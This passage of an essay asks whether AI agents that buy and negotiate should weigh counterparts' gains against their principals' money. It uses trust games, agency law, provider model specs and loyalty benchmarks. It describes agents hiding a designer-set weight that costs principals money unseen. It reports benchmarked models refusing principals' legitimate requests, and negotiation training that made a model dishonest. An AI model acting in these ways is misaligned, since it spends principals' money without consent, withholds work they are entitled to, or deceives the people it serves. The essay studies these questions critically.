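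Every group played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same language model. An "advisor" recommended moves, a "coach" commented on moves the player had planned, and a "delegate" made the move itself. Players chose on each turn whether to use the help, and the other players couldn't see what they chose. Zhu and colleagues compared the results with those of 72 groups in an earlier study that had no AI.

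Groups with access to the delegate achieved about 62% of the maximum possible surplus, compared with 54% for groups without AI. The p-value for this difference is 0.033, or 0.10 after correcting for having tested three kinds of help. The advisor and the coach made no clear difference.

Players who made all their own proposals seem to have done at least as well from the delegate as those who used it:

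| Player | Average gain, as a share of the group's maximum surplus |
|---|---|
| In a group without AI | 0.179 |
| Used the delegate for at least one proposal | 0.201 |
| Did not use the delegate for any proposal | 0.218 |

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegates proposed better trades and so improved everyone's opportunities. Players who didn't use a delegate gained 0.039 more than players in the groups without AI, or about 22%. But the p-value is 0.054, or 0.16 after correction, and because these players chose not to use a delegate, they may simply have been better bargainers.

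The results with the advisor support this doubt. Games with the advisor had about as many accepted trades as games with the delegate, and those trades created almost as much surplus. Yet players who made all their own proposals in games with the advisor did no better than players in groups without AI. If good proposals from AI were enough to help everyone else, these players should have gained too.

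Even if the benefit to other players is real, this experiment doesn't support trusting counterparts at a loss to the principal. Every trade needed the other side's consent, and both sides exchanged their chips at the same time, so nobody had to give up chips first and hope for a return. The delegate's users also appear to have gained, so using it may have been in their own interest. The gap of 0.017 between users and non-users is too small, given the uncertainty, to show that players did better by letting others use the delegate.

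The experiment also gives a reason to doubt that everyone would adopt such agents. Only 19% of participants said they would choose the delegate if they played again, while 44% preferred the advisor, often because it left them in control.

### When an agent with other aims earns more

An agent that doesn't aim at its principal's payoff might also serve her by changing how other people treat her, if they know the agent's aims. Economists call the deliberate use of this effect *strategic delegation*. The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that someone can make a threat he might not carry out himself believable by leaving the decision to a thug, or to a military commander whose motivation is known.

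*Delegation and the theory of the firm* (Vickers, 1985) applies this to a company that has a market to itself. A rival will enter only if it expects the company not to fight. Once the rival has entered, fighting costs the company more than sharing the market, so managers who maximise profit will share it. The rival foresees this and enters. If the company's managers are known to enjoy a fight, the rival stays out and the company earns more.

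Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, analyse two competing firms whose owners care only about profit but can also reward their managers for sales. Each manager knows how the other's pay works. Suppose the product costs 40 per unit to make and sells for 100 minus the two firms' total output, and that each manager decides how much to produce. Their model then gives these profits:

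| What the owners reward | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both reward only profit | 400 | 400 |
| Only the first also rewards sales | 450 | 225 |
| Both also reward sales | 288 | 288 |

A manager who is rewarded for sales will produce more, and a rival who knows this will produce less to keep the price from falling too far. The first owner therefore earns 450 instead of 400, even though her manager no longer maximises profit. But the second owner has the same incentive to reward sales, and when both do so, they each earn less than at the start.

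The result reverses if the firms sell somewhat different products and compete on price. Each owner then wants a manager who keeps prices high, because the rival will raise prices too. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, likewise finds that strategic incentives make firms compete harder when they compete on quantity and act more like colluders when they compete on price. So whether an agent should be tougher or gentler than its principal depends on how the other side responds.

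In a trust game, the principal whose agent moves first benefits only if the agent's known aims lead the counterpart to return more. In a one-off deal with nothing to secure repayment, a selfish supplier keeps everything whatever the agent's aims are, so those aims can't help the principal. An agent known to maximise total surplus may harm its principal, because a supplier who would have offered a deposit to win the order no longer needs to.

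An agent with aims other than loyalty can help its principal if the supplier makes a binding offer before the agent sends anything. The supplier might offer to return only 10.5 if he knows that a loyal agent with no alternative would accept. If he knows the agent will refuse anything below 15, he does better to offer 15. An agent that always sues can also make a contract effective when legal costs would stop a loyal agent from suing. For example, a lawsuit might bring in 16 on average but cost the principal 18. If the supplier knows the agent will sue anyway, he returns the 15 he promised, and the principal gains 5 without going to court.

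In both cases, the principal benefits from an agent that is less concerned with surplus than she might be. The first agent would turn down a deal with a surplus of 20 because of how the supplier divides it, and the second would spend 18 to recover 16. Such agents are also risky, because if the supplier doesn't believe the threat or his own agent is equally stubborn, the principal loses a profitable deal or pays for a lawsuit that costs more than it recovers.

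A generous agent could earn more for the party who moves first if counterparts repay goodwill. If a supplier returned 6 to an agent he saw as calculating but 12 to one he saw as generous, the generous agent would gain its principal 2, while a loyal one would decline the deal. Fehr and Rockenbach found some support for this, since people returned more when the truster waived a fine. But people in the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues returned slightly less when ChatGPT had made the decision to trust them, so an AI agent may not earn much goodwill.

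Strategic delegation is much more clearly useful to the party who moves second, as in Vickers's example. A supplier whose agent is known to return 10.5 out of 30, even when it could keep all of it, can win the advance just as he could with a good reputation, and he gains 19.5. On this theory, principals therefore have a stronger reason to want trustworthy agents than trusting ones. Fershtman and Judd similarly remark that each firm wants the other's manager, but not its own, to be cooperative.

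The buyer's agent must be able to verify what the supplier's agent will do, and the supplier must not be able to change his agent's instructions after he has the money. The strategies in the simulation by Willis and colleagues were computer programs, which people can read and test before using them. A supplier could publish such a program to show that his agent returns what it promises. The buyer would still need proof that the published program is the one that will decide her return.

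## Whether designers may put surplus before the principal

Principals can agree among themselves to make their agents more trusting. A designer could build the same behaviour into the product without their agreement. The agent would then lose some principals' money for the sake of counterparts, and many of those principals would never know.

The dispute is about α, the weight on the counterpart's money. May a designer give an agent a higher weight than its principal's own?

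The two weights lead to different decisions about trust only when the deal's threshold lies between them. Suppose a company gives a supplier's gain a weight of 0.05, and the designer has set the agent's weight at 0.5. If the supplier would return 15 out of 30, the agent would pay him under either weight. If he would return 6, the threshold is 1/6, so the agent pays although the company would not. The company loses 4 and the supplier gains 24. Even after counting his gain at its own weight, the company is 2.8 worse off.

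A higher weight can also cost the company money on profitable deals. Suppose one supplier turns 10 into 30 and returns 15, while another turns it into 40 and returns 12. The company gains 5 from the first and 2 from the second, but the second deal's surplus is larger (30 instead of 20). Any agent with a weight above 3/13 (about 0.23) chooses the second supplier. The company sees a profit of 2 and has no reason to suspect that it could have made 5.

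### Limits on how an agent treats counterparts

Designers also restrict what an agent may do to a counterpart, for example by forbidding it to lie to him, threaten him or break the law. None of these limits requires the agent to make him better off. An honest agent can still refuse to pay a supplier who would return 6, and the refusal leaves the supplier as well off as he was before they met.

Such limits can also cost the principal money. Suppose a lie about a rival offer would make a supplier return 15 instead of 12. Honesty then costs the company 3, almost as much as the 4 it loses by trusting the supplier who returns 6. If designers may impose the first cost, one could argue that they may also impose the second.

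The answer depends on what the company had a right to. It had a right to the 10 it started with but not to the 3 it could get only by deceiving someone, and it cannot authorise an agent to do what it may not do itself. Some bluffing in negotiations is lawful, so a company might complain that a human negotiator would have bluffed for it. But a designer who declines to build a bluffing agent only withholds a service. The company keeps its money and can do its own bargaining.

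A concern for surplus also doesn't guarantee decent treatment. If a lie would cost the supplier 1 and bring the company 20, an agent that maximised surplus would lie, while an agent that gave the supplier's payoff a weight of 0 but followed a rule against lying would not.

### The case for surplus

The simplest argument for putting surplus first is that a larger total is better no matter who receives it, and that designers should build products that bring about better results.

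The first premise is doubtful if "total" means money. Suppose a principal owns 10, a supplier owns 1,000, and each doubling of wealth is worth the same to anyone. A loss of 4 then hurts her as much as a gain of 667 would benefit him, so his gain of 24 is far too small to offset her loss. A defender can reply that the agent should add up welfare instead of money. That answers the objection, but the agent would then need to know how rich both sides are, and it would no longer be maximising surplus.

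The second premise justifies too much, because it would allow an agent to pay a supplier who was certain to return nothing, or to hand the company's money to any business that could make it grow faster. People can believe that a larger total is better without believing that anyone may spend other people's money to achieve it.

Someone who cares only about results might answer that such an agent would frighten principals away, and that a sensible designer would take this into account. Suppose an agent meets ten suppliers, six of whom would return 15 and four 6:

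| | Deals made | Principal's gain | Suppliers' gain | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal agent | 6 | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Surplus-maximising agent | 10 | 14 | 186 | 200 |

If 40% of principals stopped using the second agent when they found out, and made no trades afterward, the average surplus per principal would fall back to 120. If the four bad suppliers returned nothing, each principal would lose 10 over the ten deals, and few would stay. So even someone who cares only about total surplus has a reason to prefer loyal agents, unless principals never find out. The argument for putting surplus first is therefore strongest when the designer hides that aim from principals.

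In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a way to judge a change without comparing one person's welfare with another's. A change passes the Kaldor–Hicks test if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off. The supplier who returns 6 has gained 24, so he could hand back another 4 to cover the loss and keep 20. Every stake in the trust game passes because it creates a surplus.

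The obvious objection is that he doesn't hand back the 4, and the mere possibility of compensation doesn't make the company any richer. Kaldor himself regarded whether to pay the losers as a political question outside an economist's competence. Even if the test shows that there is something to share, it doesn't establish that anyone may impose the loss.

If the supplier could pay compensation, he could also promise it beforehand and secure the promise with a deposit. A loyal agent would accept that deal, so the designer would not need to change its weight. A defender might reply that contracts are sometimes too expensive, but a provider that serves both sides might arrange compensation more cheaply. If an advance of 10 lets the supplier deliver parts worth 11 but he delivers only 9, the surplus is 1, which is less than the price of a contract that costs 1.5. The provider could instead move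 1.2 from the supplier's account to the company's after each such deal, under terms that both have accepted. With the compensation actually paid, the company would gain 0.2 and the supplier 0.8, so a loyal agent would have reason to make the deal.

This point reflects a general result, the first welfare theorem. A competitive market reaches a Pareto-efficient outcome, even though nobody in it aims for one, provided that markets are complete and everything that matters has a price. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) extends the theorem to economies with AI agents and treats any gap between an agent's objective and its principal's welfare as an agency cost, which has to appear in the principal's budget. The trust game violates the theorem's conditions because the supplier can't sell an enforceable promise to repay. Surplus-seeking agents are therefore most useful where contracts fail, which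 is also where the principal has the least protection against loss.

A third argument relies on consent. The economist John Harsanyi argued that a person who was equally likely to end up in anyone's position would choose the arrangement with the highest average welfare. If all agents trust, principals who pay first as often as they receive payment, and in similar amounts, each gain 10 per encounter. On this argument, they would agree in advance to a rule that all agents trust, so a designer may treat them as if they had.

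But actual customers already know a lot about their positions. A household knows that it nearly always pays first, and a principal with a weight of 0 knows that she does not value the supplier's gain. Neither would agree to a rule just because it benefits the average principal.

The last step is also weak. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to a similar argument by John Rawls that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. A company that would have sold its van for $20,000 last week hasn't agreed to sell it, so a buyer can't leave the money and drive the van away. Defenders can point out that doctors treat unconscious patients on the assumption that they would agree, but those doctors have no way to ask, while a designer can ask every principal before the agent spends anything. If a principal agrees, the higher weight becomes her own instruction, and a loyal agent will follow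 it. The argument therefore gives designers a reason to propose the rule and ask for consent.

The last argument for putting surplus first is that the counterpart may be poorer than the principal. This argument is less about the total than about who gets it. But trusting at a loss is a bad way to help the poor, because it gives the most to suppliers who return the least. A supplier who returns 15 gains 15, while an equally poor one who returns 6 gains 24. The agent will also rarely know who is poor, and suppliers would have a reason to look poorer than they are.

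A defender might say that imperfect help is better than none, especially for a supplier abroad whom the principal's government will never tax or support. That is a reason for someone to help the supplier, and the principal could do so with her own money or the designer with its own revenue.

### The case for loyalty

The stake belongs to the principal, so an agent that knowingly spends 4 units of her money to give a supplier 24 is making a gift she hasn't approved. Governments limit ownership by taxing people's money and restricting how they use it, but they do this under laws that bind everyone, and a designer has no similar power.

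She also gives the agent access to her money because she expects it to act for her. If she couldn't rely on that, she would have to check every payment or write a rule for every situation, and delegating would save her little. But if the designer tells her plainly that the agent weighs the supplier's gains, and she uses it anyway, she is no longer relying on its complete loyalty.

A designer who tells the principal nothing misleads her, because she will probably assume that the agent uses the same weight she does. She can't discover the mistake from her results, since a profit of 2 looks the same whether or not the agent passed up a profit of 5.

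A tester could uncover the hidden weight by offering the agent a series of deals in which the principal always loses 1 and the counterpart's gain rises from 1 to 100. A loyal agent whose principal cares only about money would refuse them all. If the agent starts to accept when the counterpart's gain passes 5, it gives the counterpart's money about 1/5 the weight of the principal's.

Providers may also have a financial interest in surplus. Suppose a provider charges 0.2 for each completed deal. In the example of the ten suppliers, a loyal agent earns it 1.2 and a surplus-maximising one 2, while the principal's gain before fees falls from 30 to 14. The provider could sincerely say that total surplus had risen by 80. Its profit doesn't make that claim false, but it is a reason to have someone else check it. One test of the provider's motive is whether it compensates the principal. The four extra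 deals give the suppliers 96 and cost the principal 16, so a provider that cared about welfare could charge those suppliers 16 and refund the principal. If it keeps its fees and leaves her with the loss, its concern for welfare is hard to believe. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company to optimising its models for users' benefit and not for revenue. Such a rule would forbid a provider from giving surplus a higher weight in order to earn fees, though an outsider would still have to find out whether that was the provider's reason.

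The final argument concerns authority. Suppose a provider has 100,000 business customers, and once a year its agent makes a payment for each of them that costs the customer $4,000 and benefits a supplier. The provider is then moving $400 million a year from buyers to suppliers. A legislature would have to pass a law to do this, defend it to voters and submit to the courts, but a private designer does none of these things.

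Designers can correctly answer that they have to choose some weight, and that even a weight of 0 favours one side. But a weight of 0 leaves the money with its legal owner, who can still give it away. Designers can also say that dissatisfied customers, unlike taxpayers, may leave, but customers can leave over a hidden weight only if they discover it.

Disclosing the weight greatly weakens the objections about reliance and deception, but those about ownership and authority remain until the principal accepts the weight. A designer may therefore offer her an agent with a higher weight and try to persuade her to use it, but should not impose it on her.

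### What existing rules say

American agency law already requires human agents to be loyal. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) propose applying this duty to AI agents that shop for their users. They draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a widely used summary of the law, under which an agent must act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with their relationship. If a principal sends an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 and the agent finds them for $9,000, the agent can't keep the difference. By the same reasoning, the agent can't let the seller have the $1,000 just because the seller would make better use of it.

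Riedl and Desai describe two ways an AI agent could fail this standard. In one, an agent with a $500 budget for a phonograph finds two sellers of the same product. It picks the more expensive one because that seller has promised to help end animal cruelty, which fits the values the developer trained into the agent. In the other, an agent pays $450 for an item it could have bought for $425, because the agent's provider has a deal with the seller.

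The agent in the phonograph case is closer to one that pursues surplus, since nobody connected with it profits. Riedl and Desai still think such an agent would fall short of the loyalty a human agent owes. They point out that it would look helpful, because the buyer gets what she asked for within her budget and loses only a saving she never hears about.

One proposal is to train AI agents to be loyal to the principal except where loyalty would break the law. The agents would also tell third parties whom they represent, so that a seller can judge whether the buyer will pay. This requirement limits how the agent treats the seller, but it doesn't give the seller a share of the buyer's money.

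Agency law does not automatically apply to AI agents, because software cannot agree to serve or pay damages for disloyalty as a human agent can. Riedl and Desai say it is unresolved whether the company that trained or deployed the agent would be liable instead. Even where the duty of loyalty applies, the *Restatement* allows a principal to consent to conduct that would otherwise breach it, if the agent tells her the material facts and deals fairly with her.

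Anthropic and OpenAI publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (January 2026) distinguishes the people Claude acts for from those whose interests it should merely take into account. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side, but "without representing their interests". The same applies when the other side is an AI agent, even another copy of Claude.

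That passage fits an agent that observes limits in how it treats a supplier but does not give up its principal's money for him. It doesn't settle every case, because Anthropic also wants Claude to keep caring about the wellbeing of people it does not represent and doesn't specify how much. If the principal loses 1 so that a supplier gains 20, accepting that loss might count as consideration for the supplier or as representing his interests.

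Anthropic counts itself among Claude's principals, along with operators (the businesses that build products on Claude) and the users of those products. It generally trusts itself most and users least. A preference for surplus that came from Anthropic or an operator would therefore come from a principal in Anthropic's sense, although in agency law the principal is the person for whom the agent does the buying. Even so, operators may restrict what Claude does for users but should not direct it "to work against users' basic interests", and Claude should never deceive users in ways that they would object to. An operator that secretly told a shopping agent to accept losses for sellers' benefit would probably break the rule against deception, and also the rule about basic interests if the losses were large.

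OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) describes the assistant as a tool for users and developers. Its goal for other people is to prevent serious harm to them. It ranks OpenAI's own rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority unless a higher instruction gives them some. If a supplier's request for advance payment reaches the agent in that form, the agent should not obey it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company revised the document on August 18, 2026, and the listed changes mainly concern teenagers, questions with false premises and how models describe their own abilities.

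Because developers rank above users, a shopping platform could try to set the weight its agent gives to sellers' gains. OpenAI gives developers wide latitude, partly because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose customers. That reasoning applies to restrictions users notice, such as a refusal to discuss certain subjects, but not to a hidden weight, because users won't complain about a loss they can't see. OpenAI also says that people who use its own products should be able to see the important rules behind a model's behaviour, and a weight on sellers' gains would surely be such a rule. It encourages outside developers to follow this principle but doesn't require it.

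### Loyalty as something to measure and train

Two papers from 2026 present ways to score an agent's loyalty. Both focus on what the agent tells the other side and whether it gives in to pressure.

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) introduces PrincipalBench, a set of 75 conversations in which an agent represents one party and talks to another. In one example, the agent is selling a car for $15,000, and the owner has told it privately that she would accept $12,000. The agent fails if it reveals that figure, hints that she is keen to sell, or accepts $11,500 because the buyer threatens to leave. It also fails if it refuses the owner's reasonable requests, so an agent can't score well by refusing everything.

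Li and Shi tested 13 models on 36 of the conversations. Nine failed less than 20% of the time. GLM-4.6 failed 46% of the time, and GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-27B failed between 54% and 75% of the time, almost always because they refused legitimate requests. Li and Shi also wrote loyalty instructions, under which the agent treats the other party as a stranger whose credentials and urgency are bargaining tactics. These instructions helped some models and made others refuse more. In a separate test of 12 conversations, the instructions led the agent to refuse its own principal in nine, apparently because it mistook her for the stranger. Labeling each message with its speaker reduced this to three.

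PrincipalBench gives the counterpart's gains a weight of 0. That seems right for a buyer trying to find out the lowest price. But an agent that regarded all credentials as tactics would also ignore a supplier's verified record or a bank's guarantee. It would turn down deals worth 5 to the company, which is a failure of loyalty too.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, train models to be loyal. Part of the training uses conversations in which another language model plays the opponent and tries to work out the principal's secrets from the agent's reply. A judging model then scores how far the reply served the principal (U) and how much the opponent recovered (L), each from 0 to 1. The reward is

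U − 0.5L.

A reply that serves her perfectly but reveals half of the protected information scores 0.75, which is higher than the score for a reply that reveals none of it but makes only moderate progress (U = 0.67).

The training cut the leakage score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, from 37% to about 6%, and raised its score for serving the principal from 58% to about 63%. In another part of the training, the agent had to choose the option that best fitted the user's stated constraints and preferences, despite manipulated evidence in the conversation. A principal's generosity could count toward the score there if she stated it as a preference.

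The reward contains no term for the opponent's gains, and the judge marks a reply down if advantage shifts from the principal to the opponent. Huang and colleagues still treat truthfulness, legal duties and the welfare of third parties as limits that take precedence over loyalty. But they keep these limits outside the reward and leave out cases in which the law requires disclosure. The results therefore can't show whether a trained agent would respect a limit when doing so put its principal at a disadvantage.

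Training an agent to bargain hard may weaken its honesty. Li and Shi cite Anthropic's finding that training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents contributed to dishonesty. Anthropic dropped this training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating good deals. Huang and colleagues looked for the same side effect by checking 500 replies from each model they tested. At most 3.1% contained false or misleading statements, and the rates were similar before and after training. They had instructed the agent to be truthful, which may have helped.

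Both papers also assume that the other side's gain is either irrelevant or a sign that the principal has lost something. That often holds when two parties haggle over a price. In a trust game, the supplier can gain 15 while the company gains 5, and a loyal agent should want that deal. Neither score shows whether an agent can distinguish that deal from one in which the supplier gains 24 and the company loses 4.

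### Four cases

Suppose first that a provider discloses a higher weight and lets principals turn it off. The sign-up page says that the agent will accept a loss of up to $500 on a payment of $10,000 if the supplier gains at least five times as much, and that such losses will total no more than $5,000 a year. The provider deceives nobody, and a company has agreed to these terms if its purchasing manager reads the page and leaves the setting on.

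Some principals would never read the page or notice the default, and their silence doesn't show that they agree to it. The provider therefore can't justify the default just by pointing out that far more people would take part than if they had to turn the setting on. It can solve this by making everyone choose yes or no before the agent first pays anyone. It should also report what the setting has cost each principal and what suppliers have gained, so that she can change her mind. Under these conditions a higher weight is acceptable, because the principal has chosen it.

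In the second case, the agent accepts a loss of 1 that gives the counterpart 20, and the designer has told nobody that the agent will do this. The principal needs to put a weight of only 0.05 on the counterpart's gain for the deal to serve her, so many principals might approve. But that makes the secrecy harder to defend, because if most would approve, the designer could ask them and lose little. If most would refuse, the policy works only because they don't know about it. Small losses also add up if the agent accepts many of them.

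The agent may go ahead in one version of this case. Human agents often have to act on incomplete instructions, and the law gives them *implied authority* to do what they reasonably understand the principal to want. Riedl and Desai give the example of someone who must send a document overnight but hasn't been told which courier to use. An employee who spends ten minutes correcting a supplier's mistaken invoice probably has the same kind of authority, even if her employer loses a little and the supplier gains a lot. An AI agent could do likewise if the loss is trivial, it has no time to ask, and it has good reason to think its principal would approve. It should tell her afterwards and stop if she objects. The agent is relying on its best estimate of the weight she gives the counterpart's gains, and a designer who replaced that estimate with a preferred figure would still be spending her money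 without permission.

The third case has a principal with $10 million and a supplier with $20,000. If each doubling of wealth is worth the same to both, the first dollar the supplier gains is worth 500 times as much as the first dollar the principal loses. On that measure, the agent should trust the supplier even if he returns nothing. But the agent should also give him the principal's money outright, until the two are about equally rich. A designer who accepts the argument for a single payment has to explain why the agent shouldn't keep giving.

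The principal may have a duty to help people much poorer than she is, but any such duty is hers, and she may prefer to fulfil it by helping someone in greater need than this supplier. The agent can point out that a small concession would mean a lot to him and ask whether she wants to make it. If a society thinks that rich buyers should treat poor suppliers better, its legislature can require this of all such buyers, whichever agents they use. Some governments, for example, limit how long companies may take to pay their suppliers.

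Finally, the principal may be a public body. Suppose a city council buys parts from a local firm whose owner is a resident. The council exists to serve its residents, so it has its own reason to care about the owner's gain. That doesn't mean its agent should maximise surplus. Suppose also that each dollar of tax costs residents $1.30, because taxes discourage some work and investment. If the agent sends $10 and the firm returns $6, the loss of $4 costs residents $5.20 and the owner gains $24, so the council might accept it. But if an advance of $10 only lets the firm produce parts worth $11, and the firm keeps them all, the loss costs residents $13 and the owner gains $11. The agent should then decline, even though the advance would create a surplus of $1.

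The council has other reasons to be strict. If the firm won the order by promising 15 and delivers 6, a competitor who would have kept the same promise has lost the order unfairly, and honest firms may stop bidding. The council might also give a weight of 0 to a supplier who lives elsewhere.

The agent may use a positive weight here because the council chose it, so the agent is still loyal to its principal, though an unusual one. But officials are agents too, since they spend the residents' money. In Perrier's model, the gap between what the original principal wants and what the last agent pursues is the sum of the gaps at each step of the delegation. An AI agent that carries out an official's wish to favour a friend's firm adds no gap of its own, yet it still fails the residents. The council should therefore set the weight in a published decision that residents can challenge, so that the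 official who writes the agent's instructions can't set it alone.
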